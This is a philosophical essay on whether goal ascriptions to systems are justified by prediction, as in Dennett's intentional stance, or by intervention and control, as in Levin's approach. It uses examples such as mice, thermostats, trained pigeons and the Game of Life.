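# Prediction and intervention as criteria for ascribing agency

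## What a goal model is and two ways to test one

In philosophy and theoretical biology, to ascribe agency to a system is to describe it as pursuing goals. This is uncontroversial when the system is a person walking to the kitchen for a glass of water. But biologists also speak of what a bacterium seeks or what an embryo is trying to build, and engineers speak the same way about thermostats and guided torpedoes. It is much less clear what justifies these descriptions. The philosopher Samir Okasha sets out three positions on such statements in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022). They may be literally true. They may reflect a human habit of seeing ourselves in everything, in which case science should drop them. Or they may be untrue but still help investigators think.

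Two proposals for deciding whether a system has goals rely on the results of assuming that it does. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) held that a system has goals when assuming them predicts what it does. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, mainly considers whether assuming goals helps someone change what the system does.

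Levin likes to explain the issue with a hill. Put a bowling ball at the top, and Newton's laws together with the shape of the slope give its path to the bottom. Put a living mouse there and the same calculation fails. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), the long paper that sets out his approach, Levin concludes that predicting the mouse takes a model of navigation and goal-directed activity. The mouse does not break Newton's laws, of course. What the calculation lacks is the forces that the mouse's muscles will produce, and those depend on what goes on in its nervous system when it smells food or sees a hawk. (A dead mouse rolls, and the ball's equations serve well enough.)

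The mouse can also be described by what it wants and perceives. It is hungry, smells cheese at the foot of the hill and dislikes open ground, so it will go down along the hedge. This description leaves out the mouse's muscles but still gives a fair idea of where it will be in five minutes. According to Tufts University's *Frequently Asked Questions* about Levin's laboratory, predicting or controlling a bowling ball requires studying the landscape, whereas for a complex system such as a mouse, the real landscape matters less than the animal's perception of it. For example, a mouse that mistakes a dark patch painted on the grass for a hole will walk around it, although the patch would not change the ball's path.

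The account in terms of hunger, smell and fear is a *goal model*, which describes a system as working toward some state, together with whatever sensing or beliefs that requires. A *mechanistic model* describes the same system by its parts and their causal effects, without mentioning goals. A physiologist would give a mechanistic model by tracing the mouse's descent through its neurons, muscle fibres and joints. Both models can be true of one animal, since saying that the mouse wants the cheese doesn't deny that it has neurons. An observer has to choose between them only when using one for a task.

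In a mechanistic model of a household thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a circuit, which lights the furnace. The strip then warms, straightens and breaks the circuit. The goal model is just that the thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees. The 20 on the dial is its *setpoint*, the value or state that a feedback system compares its measurements with and acts to restore. *Feedback* is the return of a system's output to it as an input, as when heat from the furnace reaches the strip that controls the furnace. Only negative feedback, in which the returning signal works against the error, matters here. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding paper of cybernetics, defines negative feedback as control by the margin of error between where an object stands and a relatively specific goal.

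An *intervention* is a change imposed on a variable from outside, in place of its usual causes. Hanging a lamp over a pond at midnight is an intervention on the light, which normally depends on the sun. Freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of a day, but light, oxygen and the danger from predators all vary together, so watching the plankton does not show which of these they are keeping steady. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed using artificial light to find out. He argued that if the plankton follow the lamp, their goal is a constant light intensity, even if the behaviour evolved for a different benefit. Wright thought that benefit was oxygen. Okasha thinks it is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but agrees that a behaviour's goal can differ from its evolutionary function.

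A *perturbation* is an intervention that changes a system's surroundings or parts but leaves its supposed goal as it was, such as opening a window in January. A *goal-changing intervention* resets the state that the system works toward and leaves the system to reach the new state by itself, such as turning a thermostat's dial from 20 to 17. Both make the room colder at first. After the window opens, the furnace burns harder to bring the room back to 20. After someone turns the dial, the furnace stays off until the room reaches 17 and then holds it there. Holding a candle to the thermostat's metal strip also cools the room, but this is a perturbation because the dial still stands at 20 and only the thermostat's reading is false.

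Levin's medical hopes rest on treatments that would reset the anatomical setpoint of a patient's tissues and let the tissues do the building. His laboratory calls such a treatment a "morphoceutical".

### Persistence and plasticity

Researchers tried to say from the outside which systems have goals long before Dennett and Levin made their proposals. Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately looked only at an object's inputs and outputs. They called active behaviour purposeful when it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". This includes a torpedo that seeks its target but excludes a clock, because however orderly its movement, it runs toward no final condition. It also excludes a gun, because a person can just as well fire it at random. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague but kept the notion because they found it useful. They then reserved the word "teleological"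 for a narrower class, purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

The same paper says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but then describes a frog striking at a fly too fast for any correction. It would be odd to say that the frog stops having a goal once its tongue is out, so some purposeful behaviour seems to proceed without feedback along the way. The paper also uses feedback to explain failure. When a patient with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement, tries to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The paper compares this to a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, overcorrects and misses by more each time. A goal model that included only the patient's wish to drink would identify the aim but predict the wrong outcome. To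 predict the spill, an observer also has to know something about the mechanism.

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, later put this approach in the form that most of the literature still uses. In Okasha's account of Nagel's 1977 paper, a goal-directed system has two properties. The first is *persistence*, which means that when something pushes the system off course, changes inside it compensate. The second is *plasticity*, which means that the system can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent. The blood returns to that level whether a person has just drunk a litre of water or run ten miles in the sun, though the body restores it by quite different means in each case.

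A marble in a bowl seems to have both marks. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the side it is released, and it returns there if nudged. To avoid crediting marbles with goals, Nagel added a further requirement, "orthogonality", meant to exclude results that follow from simple physical law. Okasha finds this requirement somewhat obscure. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen excludes the marble by instead restricting goals to systems far from equilibrium, roughly those that a continuing flow of energy keeps going. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) points out that this restriction also excludes the moving patterns in Lenia, a computer-simulated world, which satisfy many of the classical marks but have no overt energy variable.

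Levin's laboratory at Tufts University says in its answers to questions that even a bowling ball has a goal of the most minimal sort, because the builder of a roller coaster must find a way to get things up the hill but can rely on them to get down by themselves. Nagel and Heylighen attribute no goal to the marble, though they and Levin would agree on every fact about how marbles and bowling balls move.

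*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* singles out a more demanding criterion, the ability to go around an obstacle, including by a route that at first leads away from the goal. This separates the mouse from the ball without any ruling about physical law. If a plank is laid across the slope, the ball rolls down to it and stops, while the mouse climbs back up a little way, goes round the end and carries on. Without the plank, both would have gone downhill. This is why Levin insisted, in the talk *Nothing in biology makes sense without teleology* at the California Institute of Technology, that nobody can study goals "from pure observation" and that one has to put barriers between the system and its supposed goal and see how well it copes.

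Even so, the marks leave a good deal to judgement. Okasha observes that Nagel and his contemporaries assumed they already knew which processes were goal-directed, apart from a few hard cases, and checked their definitions against those convictions. If those convictions only reflect a human way of looking at things, so do the definitions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) considers attempts to detect goals from behaviour and from a system's internal states, and concludes that neither approach can measure goal-directedness objectively. Levin accepts that the answer depends on the observer but denies that this makes it arbitrary, because observers can still compare how well they do with different models.

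### Prediction, control and discovery

We can make that comparison in two broad ways, by looking at what a goal model lets an observer predict or at what it lets them do.

Under the *predictive test*, a system has goals if a goal model predicts its behaviour better than the available rival models do, or with far less effort. The mouse passes because, although a complete simulation of its body might one day predict its behaviour as well as the remark about the cheese does, the remark takes almost no effort to use. A thermos flask fails the test. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* argues that no model of what a thermos knows improves on ordinary thermodynamics, either for explaining the flask or for building a better one.

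A system has goals under the *control test* if using a goal model lets an observer bring about chosen outcomes more reliably or with less effort. Levin's example in the same paper is getting a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. An engineer working from the mechanism would have to read the picture out of the bird's visual neurons, classify it, and then drive other neurons so that the bird walked to a button and pecked, which nobody can do now. A trainer can get the same result with grain, without knowing anything about neurons, because the pigeon wants the grain and can learn what brings it.

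An experimenter may intervene under either test. For example, they may lay the plank in front of the mouse only to see whether a forecast holds. Success under the prediction test is a correct forecast, while success under the intervention test is the outcome the experimenter wanted.

Under the *discovery test*, a system has goals if a goal model leads investigators to effective interventions that rival models did not suggest. Gene regulatory networks, which are sets of genes that switch one another on and off, provide an example. Researchers who want to change how such a network behaves usually assume that they must alter the genes or the connections between them. Levin's paper proposes treating the network as something that might learn, and so giving it a schedule of stimuli, as one would an animal. Studies of computer models of these networks did find associative learning, in which one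 stimulus comes to stand in for another, and the paper suggests timed pulses of drugs to exploit it. The test requires interventions that work, and learning in a computer model is still some way from a treatment, but the example shows how describing a system differently can suggest a new experiment.

Levin sometimes judges a framework only by whether it leads to experiments and discoveries that would not otherwise have happened. In the talk, Levin applied only this test and set aside explanations of past events, arguing that one can always tell a story about atoms afterwards. A later two-part article by Levin and a co-author lists "fecundity in discovery of new capabilities" among its principles and contrasts it with explaining results already obtained.

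The discovery test differs in kind from the other two because it concerns how a model helps investigators as well as what the system is like. Other people can repeat the forecast about the mouse and the work with the pigeon. But whether rival models *would* have suggested a given experiment depends on who held them and how hard those people had thought. A cleverer chemist might have had the same idea a year earlier without any difference in the cells. False models can also lead to discoveries, as when Columbus sailed west because he badly underestimated the distance to Asia. A single success may be luck, but if goal models of some tissue kept leading to interventions that worked, and nothing else did, it would be hard to believe that the tissue had no part in explaining their success.

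Dennett's test is roughly prediction and Levin's is roughly intervention, but Levin nearly always joins the two ideas. He calls his approach a variant of Dennett's intentional stance, and *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* places a system according to which model affords "the most efficient way of prediction and control". People who recommend mental language for cells also value it for more than prediction. In *Cognition all the way down*, the writer Melanie Challenger (2023) interviewed Levin and another speaker, who favoured treating cells as agents partly because it will "help you design experiments".

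Treating prediction and control as a single test causes no problems for a mouse, which passes both, or a thermos, which fails both. The difference would matter a great deal for a system that people could predict well from its parts but could steer only by thinking about its goals. It would also matter for a system whose goals helped people predict it but not steer it. Can a goal model pass one test and fail the other, and if so, which result should count?

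## Dennett: a system has goals if assuming them predicts it

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) developed his test by asking how a human opponent might predict a chess-playing computer's next move. He distinguished three methods, which he called stances.

From the *physical stance*, the opponent predicts the computer's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, following the electricity from the keys through the circuits to the type that strikes the paper. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables to do it in practice. The physical stance is more useful when something goes wrong. Anyone who sees that the computer isn't plugged in can predict that it will not move, which they couldn't learn from studying its program.

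Taking the *design stance* means ignoring what a thing is made of and assuming that it will work as its designer intended. An opponent with a copy of the program could follow the instructions by hand and arrive at the move. People do this constantly with simpler machines. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. A glance at the dial shows when it will ring, whether a spring or a battery drives it. (If somebody has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, it is time to go back to physics.)

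From the *intentional stance*, the opponent assumes the machine wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose the best move it has. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design.

The stances that take less work to use rely on more assumptions. A prediction from the design stance fails if a part breaks. A prediction from the intentional stance fails then too, and also if the parts work but the program is badly designed, for example if it undervalues its knights. Dennett saw no conflict between the stances. The same person could use the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it. The physical and design stances give mechanistic models of the computer, and the intentional stance gives a goal model, although Dennett acknowledged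 that saying what a part is for already brings in a purpose.

### The strategy step by step

If a mouse sees a cat waiting at a hole on its left and cheese at a hole on its right, we can predict that it will go right. In his 1981 paper, Dennett spells out the reasoning behind such predictions and calls it the intentional strategy.

The observer first decides to treat the mouse as a rational agent. The observer then credits it with beliefs, following Dennett's rule that a system believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The mouse therefore believes that there is a cat on the left and cheese on the right. It probably has no belief about the number of floorboards between them, although it can see them. Next, the observer gives the mouse the desires it ought to have, which for nearly any animal include food and survival. Finally, the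 observer works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predicts that the mouse will do it.

The last step assumes that the mouse can draw conclusions from its beliefs. If it believed that there was a cat on the left and that it shouldn't go left if there was a cat there, but never concluded that it shouldn't go left, the observer could not predict what it would do. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate as mistakes appear. If the mouse goes left anyway, an observer will first suspect that it didn't see the cat, and only later doubt its reasoning.

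This gives the observer considerable freedom to explain away a failed prediction. It is also circular, as Dennett showed with the example of a man standing under a tree. His standing there is evidence that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. It is also evidence that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett accepted that no single action can break the circle, but argued that it breaks in the long run because a creature's beliefs and desires must mostly be the ones it ought to have in its circumstances. An observer who keeps adding strange beliefs to save a prediction is no longer using the strategy.

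The same paper uses another example about a mouse to argue against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to predict what animals do from stimuli and bodily responses alone. In this hypothetical case, a trainer has taught the mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. Someone then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a series of movements, it should take four steps and press its nose where the bar used to be, but Dennett expected it to take a fifth step.

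A follower of Skinner could reply that the mouse had learned to get the bar down, by whatever movements. Dennett answered by imagining a man who is trained to press the button under the longer of two pictures and then shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. The man will press the button under the line that looks longer, so predicting what he does requires knowing how things seem to him as well as how they are. Dennett ran neither experiment, but few people would doubt his predictions.

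### Why the lectern has no goals

Successful prediction can't be enough for a system to have goals, because it is too easy to achieve. While lecturing at Oxford, Dennett suggested that the lectern in front of him might be a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. One can do the same for anything. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved for their mathematical version of the stance that every system has some interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though possibly a trivial one.

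Dennett objected to ascribing goals to the lectern because "we get no predictive power from it that we did not antecedently have". Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he chose its belief and desire to fit. With the mouse, the observer first chooses beliefs and desires based on what the mouse can see and what mice need, and only then finds out which way it will go.

Dennett held that a system has goals if we can predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. The predictions must be numerous and reliable, and they must not already be available without that assumption.

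Dennett's condition doesn't sharply separate systems that have goals from those that don't. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, and that he could protect an underground pump by making a better path more obvious. The advice was sound, and Dennett conceded that treating lightning as if it had beliefs and goals works a little. He saw no point in trying to separate systems that *really* have beliefs from those that are merely useful to treat that way.

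Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that a goal model should also show what different episodes of behavior have in common. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and it is not credible that physiology alone would show what these episodes share. A household thermostat does badly by this standard because the same bending strip explains everything it does. I find Bennett's requirement a useful addition because it explains why a few correct predictions about a thermostat seem to be such weak grounds for saying it has goals.

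### The Martians and the stockbroker

The condition doesn't specify whose predictions have to improve. If an engineer could predict a mouse's behavior from its parts, the mouse would have goals for most of us but not for the engineer, a result Dennett thought intolerable.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave Dennett an extreme version of the problem. Suppose that Martians arrive who are such good physicists that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to us. They see the brokers and bids on Wall Street as clouds of particles, and from these they can calculate the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance, without assuming that anybody wants anything.

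Dennett replied that the Martians could still miss a real and perfectly objective pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. They might not see that the market would have carried on in the same way if he had dialled with the other hand, spoken with a sore throat, or had a colleague make the call. Dennett compares Martians who miss this to someone who doesn't realize that many different devices could serve as the spark plug in an engine, and who therefore doesn't understand the engine.

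This is a claim about what *would* have happened, so no record of the broker's actual movements can establish it, however detailed. To check it, someone would have to intervene, first by varying the movements while keeping the order the same, and then by varying the order, perhaps by changing "buy" to "sell". In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says that whoever finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power, which experimenters can test by manipulating variables. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing the colour of the letters will matter much less than changing what passers-by understand by them.

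Dennett's test therefore already covers more than observed behaviour. He also notes that the intentional stance has practical uses, such as designing better traps by considering what an animal knows and wants to avoid. But even then, he judges a goal model by how well it predicts.

The reply to Nozick has a gap, however. Physicists this good could calculate what would have happened if the broker had used his other hand, or made any of a thousand other movements, and find the same market outcome every time. But they would have no way to say what the thousand cases had in common, or to recognize the next such case without calculating it too.

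In another of Dennett's examples, a Martian and a human both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband says he is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but has to calculate, among much else, how the car will slow down to avoid a crash at a junction five miles away. If the traffic had been a little different, the Martian would have had to redo the calculation, while the human could have kept the same prediction.

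### Patterns, compression and the Game of Life

Dennett's 1991 paper offers a way to measure what the Martians miss. He had a computer print rectangles with ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones in each row to make five black bars. The program then added a different amount of random noise to each picture.

Sending an exact copy dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If only a few dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett borrows a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls a series random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

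If a fraction *p* of the dots is wrong, identifying them takes on average about 900 × H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). That is about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 if 25% are, so describing the bars still saves something. If half are wrong, it takes the full 900 bits, and describing the bars saves nothing. Half the dots were wrong in one of Dennett's pictures. Although the same program had produced it, he thought it was a mistake to say that the bars were still there and merely impossible to discern.

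An approximate pattern is often good enough. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern, is often wrong and allows for this in the odds. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but has to do much more work for each bet. Brown may say that Jones's pattern is an illusion. Jones can reply that if it were, he would have lost his money, and he may be getting richer than Brown because he has time to place more bets. Which pattern to use depends on how serious mistakes are and how much calculation one can do.

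The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, shows how much effort this can save. It runs on a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three on is on at the next tick, and any other cell is off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid, and nothing is hidden, so anyone who applies it can predict the future perfectly.

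Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A *glider* is a group of five cells that reappears after four ticks in the same shape, one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who knows this can predict that the glider will be ten cells further along the diagonal after forty ticks, if nothing gets in its way, without working out the ticks between. Mathematicians have proved that gliders and similar objects could make up a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells. An observer who realized that the array was playing chess could predict what it would do by looking for white's best move, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

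Predicting the array's behavior from goals is less accurate here than predicting it from the mechanism. Applying the rule always gives the right prediction, but a prediction from goals can fail if the program plays badly or if stray cells drift in and wreck the machine. Dennett still counts the array as a chess player, so he does not treat goals merely as a stopgap for people who don't know the mechanism.

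The example also shows that Dennett conflates shortening a description with reducing calculation. The rule and the starting grid already describe everything that will follow completely, and far more briefly than a list of every later state would. Describing the system as a chess player mainly saves calculation, which helps a human observer enormously but matters little to a Martian who calculates without effort. Dennett can still say that the easier way to predict exists whether or not anyone needs it, but the length of a description does not by itself show how much calculation a goal model saves.

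### When two goal models predict equally well

Dennett called his position mild realism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures, something like sentences in an inner language. Richard Rorty thought that the patterns people describe as beliefs exist only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are objective and useful even though nobody could find one by cutting an object open. People are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is a matter of fact. Against Rorty, he pointed out that people have got rich by selling astrology but never by betting on the patterns it describes.

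In *The stories of Daniel Dennett*, Bayne (2024) reports that critics considered this view realism in name only. Their suspicion is clearest when two goal models compete. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman, Ella, believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree, and over the years they predict equally well. But Brown's implies that Ella will kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't.

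Dennett thinks that even if Ella does kill herself, this doesn't show that Brown was right about her. Jones can attribute the failed prediction to noise, just as Brown did when Ella ordered the lobster instead of the steak. Evidence from her last few seconds would favour Brown, but using it would mean switching to the design or physical stance. If neither account has the better record overall, and neither can improve by learning from the other's successes, Dennett thinks no deeper fact settles which gives Ella's real beliefs.

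Dennett still holds that evidence can refute a goal model, for instance when its defender has to claim that Ella took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. It can therefore be a fact that a system has goals even if there is no fact about exactly which goals it has. This is easier to accept when the disagreement is about dinner than when it is about whether Ella's life is in danger. Someone hoping to save her would care far more about that prediction than about the steak, but an overall accuracy score does not reflect the difference.

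### Why the predictions succeed

Dennett himself points out that even a perfect record of prediction seems to call for an explanation. If astrology did predict some people's lives, we would want to know why, and learning the astrologers' methods would not tell us. Similarly, one might say that the mouse's behaviour fits its supposed desires because it really has those desires and acts on them. Its predictability would then be evidence of goals, and having goals would consist in something else. Critics have pressed this objection with imagined puppets and machines that look up every response in a table. Bayne adds that Dennett, writing in *The Atlantic* in the last year of his life, gave reasons to doubt that the strong temptation to take the intentional stance towards ChatGPT settles whether it has beliefs.

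Part of Dennett's reply is that a system must have a complex internal structure if assuming it has goals predicts its behaviour on a large scale. A simple thermostat's beliefs are hardly about heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it differently. But it could be given an eye that can spot shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition would make its behaviour richer and its internal structure more complicated, and would make it harder to use the device for anything except heating a room. Dennett thought there was no single point in this process at which real beliefs appear.

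He also explains why the strategy should work. Engineers design thermostats to keep rooms warm, and natural selection has shaped animals to believe and want mostly what they ought to. An explorer could therefore make predictions about unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet, given reason to think they had evolved and some knowledge of the dangers and resources around them.

Dennett admitted that this answer, though true, is "strikingly uninformative" about how the machinery works. For example, we can safely predict that if someone asks a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five, but we learn nothing from the prediction's success about how their brains multiply. In 1971 Dennett had compared goal models to loans. A scientist who describes one part of the brain as sending a message to another borrows some intelligence, because something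 must understand the message. The scientist then has to repay the loan by finding a mechanism that needs no understanding.

Fodor argued that the orderly pattern in behaviour comes from an equally orderly one in the brain, partly obscured by noise. Dennett thought this possible but not inevitable. He showed that the striped pictures could also be made by scattering dots more thickly around five positions and then repeatedly sharpening the contrast. This produced clear bars, although the process had not started with any. A bird's wing likewise conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

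The appeal to evolution has also drawn criticism. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls it a trap to think of evolution in terms of little agents with agendas, because doing so is sometimes useful but misleading about fundamentals. Dennett looked through Godfrey-Smith's book for cases in which this way of thinking had misled biologists and found none. In *Agential thinking*, Veit (2021) agrees that the warning needed better support and tries to provide it. Veit also holds that when such language is justified, natural selection is what justifies it.

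Selection gives us reason to expect rational behaviour only in the kinds of situation in which that behaviour evolved. A newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother but can be a person. If it is a person, an observer can still predict that the duckling will follow them by attributing to it the false belief that the person is its mother. Dennett was reluctant to drop the quotation marks around "believes" here, because he thought that the less adaptable a creature's behaviour is, the more cautiously we should ascribe beliefs to it.

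## Levin: a system has goals if assuming them helps you change it

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin advises against putting quotation marks around mental words, because he sees no sharp difference between a system that knows something and one that "knows" it. Systems differ in how useful a model of them becomes when it includes knowing. He points out that Newton used one word for what pulls on an apple and on the moon, and would have missed a much more powerful idea if he had invented a second word ("shmavity") for the moon. On this view, the duckling believes that a person is its mother to the degree that assuming it has this belief helps somebody deal with ducklings.

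Like Dennett, Levin expects experiments to settle whether, and to what degree, a system has goals. But Dennett's observer plays against a chess computer and tries to predict its next move, while Levin's is an engineer with a practical task, and most of Levin's examples are about control.

Levin's laboratory at Tufts University applies this directly to goals in its published answers. It states that a goal exists whenever tools designed for goal-seeking systems, such as cybernetics, give engineers "good traction on the system". Levin and the bioethicist David Resnik repeat the definition almost word for word in *Mind Everywhere* (2026). But Levin uses "traction" loosely, for several advantages that do not always occur together.

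### Results against effort

One advantage is efficiency. Levin's 2022 paper ranks ways of dealing with a system by how much prediction and control each one yields relative to the effort and knowledge it requires. Levin and Resnik call this ratio a "reliable indicator" that an engineer has found the right level to work at. Dennett also cared about effort, but mainly the effort of calculating a prediction. Levin adds the effort of bringing about a result.

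Nobody has given the ratio any units, so it can only rank methods when the gap between them is wide. The gap is very wide for the pigeon that learned to tell dancing from martial arts. In the experiment Levin cites, *Pigeons and humans use action and pose information*, Qadri and Cook (2017) showed pigeons and people an animated human figure performing "martial arts" or "Indian dance". The sequences used several limbs at once and never repeated, and both species learned to sort them. An earlier study of the same task, *Discrimination of Complex Human Behavior by Pigeons (Columba livia) and Humans*, describes how hard the experimenters had made it. They varied the camera angle and the starting point of each video. They also chose movements that a pigeon cannot make, so the birds were unlikely to be matching what they saw to their own actions. A dancer and a fighter could briefly hold much the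 same pose, so a single frame was a poor guide.

An engineer who tried to get this performance by steering the bird's neurons would need a method that recognised a dance from any angle, and would then have to move the bird to the button without toppling it. The engineer would also have to redo much of the work for each new pigeon, since no two brains are wired exactly alike.

When a trainer uses grain instead, the pigeon's brain makes the necessary changes to its own neurons. Levin's laboratory describes learning this way, as a more effective version of what scientists attempt when they try to micromanage a brain from outside. The pigeon also works out how to recognise a dance from a new angle, which the engineer would have had to solve as a separate problem.

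The trainer doesn't need to know about neurons, but does need to know what pigeons see, what they will work for and how soon they must get it. The pigeons learned faster from moving figures than from still poses, so a trainer who used only photographs would have taken longer. It also helps to know how far ahead a pigeon looks. Levin calls the outer limit, in space and time, of the goals a system can pursue its "cognitive light cone". In his example, a rat cannot care about what will happen two months from now in the next town. Similarly, a pigeon wouldn't work for grain that will arrive in two months.

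Success in training pigeons doesn't show that the trainer needs a goal model. Levin says training works because people correctly identified pigeons as learning agents, but Skinner trained pigeons with great success without talking about what they wanted. One of his followers could say that grain after a peck makes pecking more frequent, draw up the same schedule of rewards and get the same result. This description mentions neither goals nor neurons. The trainer's advantage over the engineer is therefore evidence against starting with neurons, but it doesn't show that the trainer should start with goals. Better evidence would come from testing a prediction that someone could make from the goal model but not from the schedule of rewards, such as that the pigeon will walk round a screen to reach the button if it is moved behind it.

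A system without goals can also have a good ratio of effect to effort. Someone who drops a match in a dry forest gets an enormous result for almost no effort, but the forest did not have the goal of burning. Levin and Resnik's own example, a leg that regrows for a year and a half after one day's treatment, resembles the match in this respect. They would have to reply that they also require persistence and plasticity. A fire burns whatever the wind and fuel allow, and does not seek a way across when it reaches a wide river.

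### The axis of persuadability

Levin places systems along an "axis of persuadability" according to the kind of intervention that controls each of them best. A mechanical clock is at the left end. Nobody can reward it or reason with it, so anyone who wants to change its behavior has to understand its mechanism in some detail and alter it. A thermostat is further right. Its owner must know how to read and reset the setpoint, but not how the furnace will reach it. A trainer can change the goals of a dog or a horse without knowing where or how the animal stores them, because the animal revises them itself in response to rewards and punishments. Human beings are at the right end, because an argument can change their plans and values. According to *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, someone who places a thermostat too far to the right credits it with hopes and dreams that are no help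 in running it, while placing a system too far to the left leads to a hopeless amount of micromanagement. Levin adds that the axis is not a ladder that evolution climbs.

His best everyday example of using the axis involves a refrigerator. Someone who wants to eat less locks it in the evening and leaves the keys somewhere their midnight self will be too lazy to go. They know this later self will want food and care little about next year's health, so they hide the keys instead of taping a leaflet about cholesterol to the door. An accurate model of the midnight self's goals and limitations lets them choose an intervention that will work without using any physiology.

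From left to right, an engineer needs to know less about a system's parts, but other demands grow. Talking a friend out of a bad investment, for example, requires knowing what the friend believes about it and which arguments they will listen to. "Control" also becomes an odd word for the relationship. The laboratory concedes in its answers that, toward the right end, each side may change the other's mind. Someone who argues honestly may end up being persuaded, and this would hardly show that the other person lacked goals.

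### Leaving the system to get on with it

Levin also ties goals to delegation. According to his laboratory, the word "goal" is useful when an engineer can leave part of a job to the system and trust it to "do stuff when you're not around". For example, a family that goes away in January can leave the thermostat at 10 degrees to stop the pipes freezing, without knowing which nights will be cold or when the furnace will run.

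The family could also leave an electric heater on a timer. It would run just as reliably while they were away, two hours every night, but the pipes might still freeze on the coldest night. Running unattended is therefore too weak a condition. The thermostat is worth trusting because it adjusts to weather the family did not foresee, whereas with the timer they have to foresee the weather themselves.

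Dennett had noticed something similar. In his example, the human who predicts that Mrs Gardner's husband will arrive with a bottle of wine knows the outcome without knowing how it will come about. Levin applies the same idea to controlling a system. Because the thermostat will reach 10 degrees on its own, somebody can set that goal and leave the steps to the thermostat. Dennett's chess player only wants to predict the computer's next move, so has no reason to use goals this way.

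### The thermos and the bowling ball

If a system has goals whenever it helps to assume them, it must be possible for a system to fail that test. Levin's example of one that fails is a thermos flask. An old joke asks how the flask knows whether to keep a drink hot or cold, but a model of what the flask knows adds nothing to the thermodynamic explanation.

The vacuum between a thermos's walls slows heat flow in both directions, which explains why it keeps tea hot and ice water cold. From this, a manufacturer can work out that improving the thermos means improving the vacuum, the reflective coating or the stopper. Assuming that the thermos wants the tea to stay hot wouldn't suggest any further improvements. Nobody can train a thermos by repeatedly filling it with tea, and nobody can fool it. Dennett emphasized the possibility of error when Challenger interviewed him with Levin. He said that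 quite simple mechanisms can make mistakes because they use information, while a stone can't. Holding a candle to a thermostat makes it leave a cold room cold, but no equivalent trick works on a thermos.

So far the test seems to withhold goals where it should, but Levin's laboratory also holds that bowling balls have "nano-goals", since they obey least-action laws. These laws describe motion in terms of a whole path. Of all the paths a ball could take between two points in a given time, it takes one that minimizes a quantity called the action, or at least one where slight changes to the path leave the action unchanged. The laboratory argues from delegation, since the builder of a roller coaster can leave the descent to the ball, and concludes that the ball's goal-directedness is tiny but "not 0".

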